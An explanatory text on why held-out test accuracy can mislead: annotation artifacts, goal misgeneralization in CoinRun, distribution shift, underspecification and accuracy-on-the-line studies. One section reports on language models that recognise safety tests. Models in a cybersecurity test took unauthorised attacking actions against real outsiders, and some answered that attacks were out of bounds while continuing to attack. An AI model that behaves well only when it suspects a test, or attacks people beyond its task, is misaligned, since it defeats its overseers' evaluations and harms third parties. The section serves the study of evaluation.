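Ramos and colleagues also tested whether the traces affect object recognition. Their classifier gives an image the label of the training images with the most similar features. In one version, training images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image, and the other training images were compressed differently. In a second version, the wrong classes matched the test image instead. Accuracy could rise in the first version and fall in the second, although people often can't tell differently compressed images apart. A random split would reproduce the first version if, for instance, most pictures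 of one disease came from one clinic's software. The researchers created the link between compression and class artificially, so it remains unclear how often existing datasets contain one this strong.

### Annotators' habits and word overlap in sentence pairs

Text datasets reflect the writing habits of the people who write them. In natural language inference, a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). For SNLI, a large dataset of this kind, paid workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence of each type. The training and test sentences came from the same procedure, so they share the workers' habits.

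In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave a simple text classifier only the second sentence of each pair, although the correct label depends on both. It still chose the right label for about 67% of the SNLI test pairs, compared with about 34% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it scored about 53%. The workers who wrote the second sentences had often created a contradiction by adding a negative word such as "nobody", and an entailment by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal".

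This score shows that the labels leaked into the second sentence, but a model that reads both sentences might not use the leak. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the test set into the pairs that their one-sentence classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of the three full models they tested scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the pairs the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. The 14-point drop from the whole set to the pairs it got wrong probably overstates how much the models relied on the workers' habits. Pairs that a classifier gets wrong are also more likely to be ambiguous or mislabelled, which would lower any model's score.

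McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, avoided this problem by creating new pairs to test whether models relied on word overlap. In MultiNLI, if all the words of the second sentence also occur in the first, the answer is usually entailment. A model that learned this rule and ignored word order would conclude from "The judge was praised by the lawyer" that the judge praised the lawyer. McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate thousands of pairs with complete overlap, only half of them entailments.

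BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored about 84% on MultiNLI's own test data. On the new pairs, it was nearly always right when the answer was entailment. When the answer was not entailment, it was right about a fifth of the time or less on each of the three types of pair, whereas guessing between the two answers would have been right about half the time. If the new sentences had only been harder or unfamiliar, BERT should have made mistakes when the answer was entailment too.

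MultiNLI's test data could hardly have revealed this. Among about 390,000 training pairs, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 with complete overlap that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it. If the test data have the same proportions, a model that gets every contradicting pair wrong loses less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers added pairs like their new ones to the training data, BERT learned to get most such pairs right, so the network had been capable of the task. But the added pairs came from templates similar to those used for testing, so BERT may have learned something about the templates as well.

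### The coin at the end of the level

A game-playing agent can have the same problem with its goal. CoinRun is a platform game in which a program generates each level. The agent starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which earns it a reward. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right.

The usual held-out test for such an agent is a set of new levels from the same program. This reveals whether the agent has memorised the layouts of its training levels, because it can't get through new ones by repeating old moves. But the test can't distinguish an agent that pursues the coin from an equally skilled one that pursues the end of the level. The program always puts the coin at the end, so both agents collect the same reward, however many levels the test includes.

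In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on the standard game and then tested them with the coin at random positions. The agents often ran past the coin and on to the end of the level. They still got past the obstacles, so the unfamiliar images probably hadn't just confused them, since confused agents should have run into enemies or got stuck. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

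They also trained agents with the coin at a random position in a small share of the levels. These agents missed the coin less often, which suggests that its fixed position in training had caused the failure. The original agents might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level or to move right whenever possible. Distinguishing these would require levels that end somewhere else, not just levels with the coin moved.

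## Distribution shift between the test set and deployment

The CoinRun agents collected coins reliably until researchers moved the coin. In ordinary use, such changes happen unplanned. A hospital buys a new scanner, or an illness becomes rarer, and the model starts receiving cases unlike those in its test set. The held-out score is still a correct estimate of accuracy on the old cases, but it may not match the accuracy users get on the new ones.

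### Changed inputs, changed labels and changed relations

Let x be an input, such as an image, and y its label. We can write the probability of meeting a particular pair in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x)·P(y | x) = P(y)·P(x | y).

Here P(y | x) is the probability of the label y given the input x, and P(x | y) is the probability of the input x among cases with the label y. Shifts differ in which of these factors change between the test distribution P and the deployment distribution P′. The standard names for the main types are covariate shift, label shift and concept shift, all listed in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

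In covariate shift, the inputs change, but the right answer for any given input does not:

P′(x) ≠ P(x), P′(y | x) = P(y | x).

For example, another laboratory may stain its tissue slides more darkly, though a pathologist would still reach the same diagnoses. A model that had learned the right answer for every possible image would need no correction, but real models learn from a limited range of images and may perform poorly outside it.

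In label shift, some classes become more or less common, while the cases within each class stay the same:

P′(y) ≠ P(y), P′(x | y) = P(x | y).

Suppose a model detects 90% of the tissue samples that contain a tumour and correctly clears 80% of the others. On a test set in which half the samples contain a tumour, its accuracy is 85%, and 82% of its alarms are right. Suppose that only 2% of the samples it sees in deployment contain one. Out of 1,000 samples, the model finds 18 of the 20 tumours but also raises 196 false alarms. Its accuracy falls only to 80.2%, but just 8% of its alarms are right.

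If the new class frequencies are known, Bayes' rule can correct the predicted probabilities. The correction multiplies the odds of a tumour by the new ratio of tumours to healthy samples and divides them by the old one. A sample with a 90% probability of a tumour in the balanced test set has odds of 9 to 1. In deployment, where 2% of samples are tumours, the odds are 9 × (2/98) = 0.18, a probability of about 16%.

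In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes:

P′(y | x) ≠ P(y | x).

In the coloured digits example of concept shift, a red digit belonged to class 1 about 85% of the time in the pooled training batches and about 10% of the time after the reversal. Adhikarla and colleagues give the example of a stock market that changes suddenly because of factors absent from a prediction model's training data. Label shift also changes P(y | x), as the tumour example shows, but only through the change in class frequencies. In general, data from before a concept shift does not contain the new relation between x and y, however much data there is.

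Real shifts often combine these types. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) describes automatic wildlife cameras that differ in lighting, angle and vegetation, and in how often each species walks past. Both the kinds of picture and the label frequencies therefore change when a model is used with a new camera.

### A change in the mix of groups

Accuracy can also fall when every case in use is of a familiar kind, because the proportions have changed. If a share q_d of the cases comes from group d, and the model's accuracy in that group is A_d, its population accuracy is

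A = Σ q_d·A_d.

Suppose a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds is right about 97% of the birds on their usual background and 60% of those on the other one. If the test set mixes the two groups 95 to 5, the accuracy is

0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 60% = 95.2%.

If the two groups are equally common in use, it is

0.50 × 97% + 0.50 × 60% = 78.5%.

Overall accuracy falls by 0.37 percentage points for every percentage point of the mix that moves from the easy group to the hard one, even though the model and its accuracy within each group stay the same.

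Another model might be 95.2% accurate on each group, which would give it the same held-out score, but its accuracy would not drop when the mix changed. If developers measured accuracy separately for each group, they could calculate a model's overall accuracy for any mix in advance, and it could never fall below the accuracy on the worst group. This holds only if the cases within each group stay the same, and they may change if, for example, new species arrive.

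### Satellite images across years and regions

Koh and colleagues assembled the ten datasets in WILDS to measure shifts that arise in practice. In one, a model identifies the type of building or land use in a satellite image. According to the longer version of *WILDS* (2020), the training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, so the test measures how well a model performs on later construction. The training and test sets cover the same five regions of the world, but far fewer of the images come from Africa than from the Americas.

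The model's accuracy was 55.3% on test images from the Americas and 32.8% on those from Africa. An average over all regions would poorly predict the accuracy for a user in either place. The shortage of African training images is a likely cause of the difference, but the African test images may also be harder. To separate these explanations, one would have to keep the test images fixed and vary the training data, as Torralba and Efros did with their car pictures.

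Another WILDS dataset contains small patches of tissue from breast cancer patients at five hospitals, and none of the training patches come from the test hospital. Earlier research on similar data suggests that images differ between hospitals mainly because of staining. Koh and colleagues balanced the classes, so that half the patches contain a tumour. The dataset therefore tests the effect of a change in the images but not of a change in how common tumours are, and a good score on it would not rule out the many false alarms in the earlier example.

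On all ten WILDS datasets, models trained in the standard way did substantially worse outside the training distribution than inside it, and existing methods for coping with shift did not close the gap. But Koh and colleagues only included datasets with a large drop in performance. They also considered datasets from areas such as education, policing and robotics, and left out those where the shift made no appreciable difference. So WILDS is good evidence that natural shifts can make performance much worse, but not of how often this happens.

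### How shift adds to the earlier failures

Relying on a spurious feature does not lower a model's accuracy until the feature's correlation with the label weakens. Suppose a model predicts the label from colour alone, and the two match in 85% of test cases but only 60% of cases after release. The model's accuracy falls to 60%, but its held-out score stays at 85% because the test data was collected before the change.

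The bird example is the same failure described in terms of groups. With a mix of 95 to 5, the background predicts the kind of bird very well. An even mix removes this correlation just by making the rare combinations more common, so the background no longer predicts anything.

Contamination and repeated use of a test set raise the score before release, while distribution shift lowers accuracy afterwards, so the two errors add up. The model in the contamination example scored 73% but got only 70% of new items right. If a shift then lowers its accuracy by 10 points, to 60%, nobody can tell from the 13-point difference alone how much each cause contributed.

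### Models that tie on the test set and differ elsewhere

In the coloured digits example, a model that ignores colour gets a lower held-out score. Often, though, a model with the intended rule would score just as well as one with a spurious rule. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data. Which model the developer gets may then depend on something arbitrary, such as the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and other chance elements of training.

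They illustrate this with a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows at a rate of

β − 1/D,

where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is how long that person stays infectious. Data from the first weeks determine only the difference. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 1.2 with D = 1. Both fit the early data equally well. But in the model's equations, 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and only 1.5% in the second. Held-out days from the same early weeks could not settle which forecast is right.

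D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, varying only the random seed. They also made 30 versions of a larger network, BiT, with the same pretraining, varying only the seed and starting weights of the final training stage. They tested all the networks on distorted copies of the ImageNet validation images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracies in percent, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

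| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation images | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

ResNets one standard deviation above and below the average differ in accuracy by 0.2 points on ordinary images and by almost 5 points on pixelated ones. The held-out scores gave no useful indication of which networks would handle the distortions best, because the differences between those scores were about as large as chance would produce. Held-out accuracy is far more informative when it varies widely between models, as it did in the ImageNetV2 comparison.

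The drops in accuracy, however, come mainly from what the networks have in common, not from the seed. Every ResNet did very badly on pixelated images, and their accuracies on ObjectNet were all within about a point of each other. Networks with nearly identical accuracy can still fail on quite different images. Pairs of ResNets disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of the ordinary images from the same classes.

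The seed had a much larger effect on some behaviors of language models. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times with different seeds, then trained each version further on each task in 20 separate runs. For a task that involved rating how similar two sentences are, they checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". They did the same for other professions and correlated the results with the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, although their scores on the ordinary test were all between 0.87 and 0.90.

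Test scores and reliance on gender were only weakly related (rank correlation 0.21), so a model could score well without relying on the stereotype. D'Amour and colleagues found an even weaker relationship on sentence pairs. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MultiNLI, and these scores had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy on McCoy and colleagues' word-overlap pairs.

Simpler models than large neural networks can also have this problem. Genetic risk scores are usually weighted sums of genetic variants, and many variants nearly always occur together, so one can stand in for another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 such scores for eye pressure, each with a different choice of stand-ins. The scores performed similarly on held-out British participants but varied much more on participants from other backgrounds, and the correlation between a score's performance in the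 two groups was only 0.135. Variants that occur together in one population may not do so in another.

The evidence from medical imaging is less clear-cut. Ten versions of a network for diagnosing eye disease varied more in performance on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. D'Amour and colleagues found that the smaller number of images from that camera (287 compared with 3,712) probably could not explain the difference. Versions of a network that classifies skin conditions also varied noticeably in accuracy on some skin types, but the variation looked larger than sampling noise for only one type, and the researchers describe that result as exploratory.

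### Changes over time and changes caused by use

A model trained on hospital records can come to depend on routines that may not last. D'Amour and colleagues studied a network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using records from 703,782 US Department of Veterans Affairs patients from 2011 to 2015. Doctors diagnose the condition from blood tests. Most patients have these in the morning as part of a broad routine panel, while those who need closer monitoring may have extra, narrower tests at other times. The time of a test and the other tests ordered with it therefore provide information about risk, even without the results.

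Staffing and ward routines differ between hospitals and can change from year to year. To simulate such a change, the researchers moved all the events in the test records to a different time of day and, in a second version, also deleted blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. They tested 15 networks, with five random seeds for each of three designs, that had all performed similarly on the unaltered records. On the altered records, the networks did worse and their results varied more. When two networks differed only in the seed, most of their changed decisions were for different patients or times.

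Some of this has a medical basis, since kidney function varies over the day and the deleted tests contained some medical information. The experiment also simulates a change in routine instead of following a hospital through one, so it doesn't measure how fast accuracy decays. But a network trained without the time of day did equally well on the unaltered test data. Ignoring colour in the coloured digits lowered held-out accuracy by about ten points. Here, the developers could apparently have removed the dependence on the time of day without lowering held-out accuracy, but the held-out score gave them no reason to do so.

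Using a system can also change the data it receives. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The training and test photographs contained those marks because a doctor had already examined the patient. If a clinic uses the classifier to help decide which lesions are suspicious, nobody has drawn the marks yet, so the classifier receives photographs without them.

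Successful predictions can also cause a shift. Suppose a model warns about 1,000 patients, of whom 600 would develop kidney injury without treatment. On old records, 60% of its warnings are right. If doctors act on the warnings and prevent half the injuries, only 300 of the patients develop one, and only 30% of the warnings appear right. This is a concept shift, since patients with the same records now have a different outcome, and the model appears to get worse because its warnings are helping. Retraining it on the new records without noting who received treatment could teach it that such patients are at low risk, and it might stop warning about them.

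A test set collected before release can't contain these effects, however large it is, because the doctors in it acted without the model's warnings.

### Safety tests that a model can recognise

A language model may respond to the difference between a test and real use. Developers test whether such models take harmful or forbidden actions by giving them tasks in simulated settings. If a model can tell that it is in a test and behaves differently as a result, the formula for a mix of groups applies again. Suppose a model never takes a forbidden action when it recognises a test but does so in 20% of other cases. If it recognises 90% of tests, the tests show a rate of

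0.90 × 0% + 0.10 × 20% = 2%.

If the model misclassifies 5% of real cases as tests, the rate in deployment is 0.95 × 20% = 19%. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 2% more precisely.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, faced a version of this problem after an incident in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), models in a cybersecurity test took unauthorised actions against real people who were not involved in the test. The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs, with the cyber safeguards of its general-release models switched off. Because these conditions differ from those of an ordinary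 release, that share is not an estimate for ordinary users.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios that resembled the incident. Mythos 5 attempted to attack an outside party in 60% of runs. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0% of runs, respectively. On its face, this is a large improvement in safety.

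But the newer Anthropic models also recognised the purpose of the test much more often. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) was being tested in only 2% of runs, but identified this purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. UK AISI urged similar caution about another set of tests, in which Mythos Preview continued an act of sabotage 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did.

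The findings do not show that the newer models would behave badly in real use, since these models could be both safer and better at recognising tests. All the follow-up experiments were simulations of cybersecurity tasks, so there is no rate from real use to compare with the test rate. The researchers also relied mainly on the models' written reasoning and answers to questions to judge whether they had recognised a test. A model could recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention the possibility without acting on it.

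Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, attempted an attack in 32% of runs, but in 89% of them it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might be more careful if it believed real people were involved. Its actions still broke the rules of the task, so Järviniemi and colleagues count them as violations, but the rate may overestimate how often the model would attempt attacks in real use.

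A test may differ from deployment in its format even if the model doesn't recognise it as a test. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary Mythos 5 had written of its work shortly before the attack in the original incident, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. When they asked the model directly, it usually answered that an attack would be out of bounds and harm someone, but when they let it continue the task in a simulation, it kept attacking in every run they observed. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Most of the other models tested showed a similar mismatch, though its size depended on how the researchers worded the question. A safety test made up of questions would have made these models look much safer than they were during the task.

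A model's belief that it is in a simulation may also be wrong. In the original incident, Mythos 5 described real people as part of the exercise, and in later experiments it often defended this conclusion with arguments that did not support it. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says that nothing in the test is real, since it may think the same in deployment.

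## How well held-out accuracy predicts accuracy after a shift

A held-out score that is too high can still help in choosing between models, as long as the model that does better on the test set also does better in deployment. On the new test sets for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SQuAD, scores fell but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Those test sets were made to resemble the originals, though, and data in deployment can differ much more. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) therefore looked for the same pattern under a wide range of shifts.

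### More than 3,000 models

Researchers trained models on one distribution, measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from that distribution and on data from a second one, and plotted one accuracy against the other. The models, more than 3,000 in all, ranged from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks.

They plotted the accuracies on the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the number that a standard normal variable falls below with that probability. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in accuracy after the shift that is explained by a straight line on this scale.

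| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | Other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
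| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Training for longer, using different settings and changing the amount of training data moved the CIFAR-10 models along the line but not off it, even when the training set was cut to 1% of its usual size. For most of these shifts, improving a model's held-out accuracy also improved its accuracy after the shift by a predictable amount.

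In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues had already found such lines for ImageNet models on ObjectNet and on video frames. They argue that any measure of robustness should control for ordinary accuracy, because a new training method can raise accuracy after a shift just by making the model better in general. The method adds robustness only if its models lie above the line. By this standard, methods meant to make models robust often gave no added robustness to natural shifts. Robustness to synthetic changes, such as added noise, predicted robustness to natural ones only weakly, if at all. Training on more diverse data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts.

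### Difficulty and skill

Recht and colleagues give a simple model that produces such a line. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier labels the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It has a 50% chance of being right on an image whose difficulty equals its skill and an 84% chance on an image one unit easier. Within a test set, the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².

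To get the accuracy on the whole test set, think of each answer as involving a random draw Z from the standard normal distribution. The classifier is right if Z ≤ s − τ, which is the same as Z + τ ≤ s. The sum Z + τ is normal with mean μ and variance σ² + 1, so the accuracy is

A = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

On the probit scale this becomes z = (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), a linear function of skill. The same holds for a second test set with its own mean and variance. Eliminating s from the two equations gives a straight line:

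z₂ = u·z₁ + v,

u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1), v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1).

If the new images are harder on average but vary equally in difficulty, u is 1 and v is negative. Every classifier then loses the same amount on the probit scale, which is a different number of percentage points depending on where it started. For v = −0.3:

| Old accuracy | Old z | New z | New accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
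| 50% | 0.00 | −0.30 | 38.2% | 11.8 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.54 | 70.6% | 9.4 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.98 | 83.7% | 6.3 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 2.03 | 97.9% | 1.1 |

The better classifiers lose fewer points, so the 90% classifier's lead over the 80% one grows from 10 points to 13. On the ordinary scale, this gives a slope above 1, as with CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2.

Recht and colleagues warn against taking this as the true explanation. The model assumes that the same images are hard for all classifiers, so two classifiers that tie on the old test set must also tie on the new one. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNets are a counterexample, since they tied on the original test set but differed in accuracy on pixelated images.

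### Exceptions to the line

The clearest exception in Miller and colleagues' study was Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of tissue patches from five hospitals. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95% on patches from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images also weakened the relation, to an R² of 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the photographs, so that noise in different pixels varied together the way pixels in real images do.

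Miller and colleagues chose this second kind of noise because of a mathematical model they had analysed. In it, each of two classes is a round cloud of points in d dimensions, with spread σ, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their spread by γ, and also displaces the centres by an amount β in a random direction. With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier's old and new accuracies on the probit scale, z and z′, then satisfy

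|z′ − (α/γ)·z| ≤ (β/(γσ))·√(2·ln(2/δ)/d).

With many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction the classifier relies on, so the displacement hardly affects its accuracy. If β/(γσ) is 0.5, then with 95% probability the deviation from the line is at most 0.14 in 100 dimensions (up to about 5 percentage points of accuracy) and at most 0.004 in 100,000 dimensions (less than 0.2 points).

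The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. If the shift changes features that only some classifiers rely on, classifiers with equal held-out accuracy can have very different accuracy after the shift. Pretraining can also move a model off the line, because the additional data may contain information about the shift. On the wildlife pictures, pretrained networks followed a different line from networks trained from scratch.

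### The same designs trained on different data

A benchmark may also help researchers choose which network designs to develop, even if the trained models don't work on other data. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested whether the designs that do better on ImageNet also do better on a very different dataset. They built one of the same scale, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, but made it as different from ImageNet as they could. The two datasets share no classes. Software selected the new images from a web crawl using only their captions, and nobody checked the labels, so they are much noisier than ImageNet's.

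Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known designs, from AlexNet to vision transformers, from scratch on ImageNot. They gave every design the same tuning budget, fixed in advance, because they knew the expected ranking and might otherwise have kept tuning a design until its rank matched.

The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. When Salaudeen and Hardt divided every accuracy by AlexNet's, the results on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99, and the line fitted to them had a slope of 1.01.

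This is strong evidence that the progress in network design was not specific to ImageNet's pictures. It is weaker evidence about how designs with similar accuracy compare, since the nine designs were milestones chosen for their influence. When the researchers repeated the training on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, the error bars of most of the best designs overlapped in some comparisons. The experiment also doesn't test how well a network trained on ImageNet performs after a shift, because the researchers trained every network on the new data before testing it. Freiesleben and Zezulka reach a similar conclusion from a review of other ImageNet variants, where accuracies dropped a lot but rankings were stable.

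### Higher held-out scores with lower accuracy after the shift

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked more closely at Camelyon17. They took ten networks pretrained with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten new seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Among classifiers built on the same network, those with higher held-out accuracy were usually less accurate on patches from the new hospital.

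The held-out accuracies in this experiment covered a narrow range. To widen it, Teney and colleagues also trained classifiers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed the classifiers in each group to rely on different features. In this larger collection, accuracy at the new hospital rose with held-out accuracy and then fell, so the classifier with the highest held-out accuracy was not the best one for the new hospital.

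Earlier studies could easily have missed this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and put all ten networks in one plot, the falling trend disappeared. The points formed a vertical band because held-out accuracies were nearly equal while accuracies at the new hospital varied widely. Researchers who keep only the models with top held-out scores can miss a trade-off in the same way, because the models they discard are the ones that could reveal it.

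Teney and colleagues found that the two accuracies were inversely related, to varying extents, on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds. They acknowledge they can't say how common such cases are. On Camelyon17, the best published methods, which build in knowledge about the task, beat all of these classifiers on both measures, so the trade-off isn't a fixed property of the task.

Wrong training labels can turn a positive relation between held-out accuracy and accuracy after a shift into a negative one. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world partly predicted the label. In one version, they corrupted labels with a probability of 50%.

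| Training labels | Fit to the training set | Held-out and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Perfect | Rise together |
| Noisy | Perfect | Move in opposite directions |
| Noisy | Imperfect, for example because training stopped early | Rise together, less closely |

The object in a picture can't explain a wrong label, so a network that fits the label must use irrelevant details of the image. Each detail it uses is another way for a shift to change its answer. More data may not help, because the number of wrong labels grows with the dataset. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised held-out accuracy but lowered accuracy after the shift.

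A label noise rate of 50% is extreme. Volkov and colleagues counted about 12% of ImageNet's validation labels as wrong, and the accuracies of ImageNet models still fall close to the line. In a similar experiment with coloured digits, Sanyal and colleagues found that held-out accuracy and accuracy after the shift were positively related at low noise rates and negatively related only at higher rates.

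### When the relation turns negative

The coloured digits from Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment show what decides between the two patterns. On held-out images from the pooled training batches, the colour rule is right 85% of the time and the shape rule 75%. Suppose a model follows colour on a randomly chosen share w of the images and shape on the rest. Its held-out accuracy, in percent, is

75 + 10w.

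If colour is right p% of the time after a shift, while shape is as reliable as before, the accuracy becomes

75 + (p − 75)w.

For each point of held-out accuracy that a model gains by relying more on colour, its accuracy after the shift therefore changes by (p − 75)/10 points.

| Accuracy of the colour rule after the shift | Change per held-out point gained |
|---|---|
| 80% | +0.5 |
| 75% | 0 |
| 60% | −1.5 |
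| 10% | −6.5 |

A weaker link between colour and label reverses the order of the models only if colour becomes less reliable than shape, the feature it displaces.

The models must also differ in how much they rely on colour. Suppose they all follow colour on 40% of the images and differ only in how well they recognise shapes. When the colours reverse, every model's accuracy falls by 0.4 × 75 = 30 points, and their order stays the same. The models can therefore fall on a perfect line even if they all rely heavily on a spurious feature.

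According to Teney and colleagues, the relation between held-out accuracy and accuracy after a shift is positive under mild shifts and inverse under larger ones. Size alone can't determine the relation, since artificial fog visibly alters every picture, yet accuracy on the foggy pictures still rose with held-out accuracy in an almost perfect line. Held-out accuracy ranks models correctly if the differences between them come mainly from features that remain useful after the shift, but the ranking can reverse if they come mainly from features that become misleading.

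Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive general conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and show that models' accuracies before and after the shift no longer fall on a line under these conditions. They find that most of the leading benchmarks for distribution shift still show the line. They argue that these benchmarks therefore lack the harmful changes they are supposed to test for. A benchmark without such changes can't show that spurious features seldom matter in practice, which is what researchers had taken the lines to suggest. To find better test data, they recommend looking for events that change the data from outside, such as a pandemic.

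### Averages that conceal failing subsets

Even when average accuracy on a shifted test set rises linearly with held-out accuracy, the relation can be negative for most of the images in the set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections to predict whether an image showed any abnormality, and tested them on a fifth collection. Across the models, held-out accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on all 71,433 test images. The researchers then searched for a subset of test images with the lowest possible correlation, and found one of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60.

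This is possible because the gains and losses can differ in size. A model that is 2 points worse than another on 77% of the images and 10 points better on the remaining 23% is about 0.8 points better overall.

A search through so many possible subsets could find a negative correlation by chance. The researchers guarded against this by choosing the images with one group of models and measuring the correlation on another. The negative correlation weakened but remained when the two groups contained different families of networks. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the search had not merely collected hard or mislabelled images.

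The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up about half of a set of online comments, a quarter of a set of wildlife photographs, and 6% of a set of sketches.

It is less clear what the selected X-rays have in common. One category of findings in the membrane around the lungs appeared in 68% of them and 61% of the full set, a difference too small to define the subset. The search picks individual images and gives no rule for recognising similar ones, so a hospital could not use it directly to tell for which new patients a higher-scoring model would be less accurate. Reliance on spurious features would explain the negative correlation, but the correlation doesn't identify the feature responsible.

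### Ranking models and forecasting their accuracy

Even when the line is reliable, predicting a model's accuracy after a shift takes both its held-out score and the parameters of the line, as *Data Curation Matters* (2025) points out. Estimating those parameters requires labelled data from after the shift, which developers usually lack before release. In the difficulty and skill model, a shift of −1 instead of −0.3 would lower the accuracy of the 80% and 90% classifiers to 43.7% and 61.1%. The second would still be better, but a user couldn't tell from its held-out score alone whether to expect 84% or 61% accuracy after the shift.

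A ranking is also less certain for models with similar scores. An R² close to 1 describes the fit across all the models, from very weak to very good. Small departures from the line can still reverse the order of two models with similar scores, as happened among the four best ImageNet models on ImageNetV2.

Salaudeen and Hardt argue that a good benchmark should primarily provide robust rankings, not accuracy figures that hold elsewhere. Hardt makes the same case in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Rankings suit researchers who must decide which design to develop further. A hospital also has to decide whether the best available model is good enough to use at all, and it can't determine that from a ranking.

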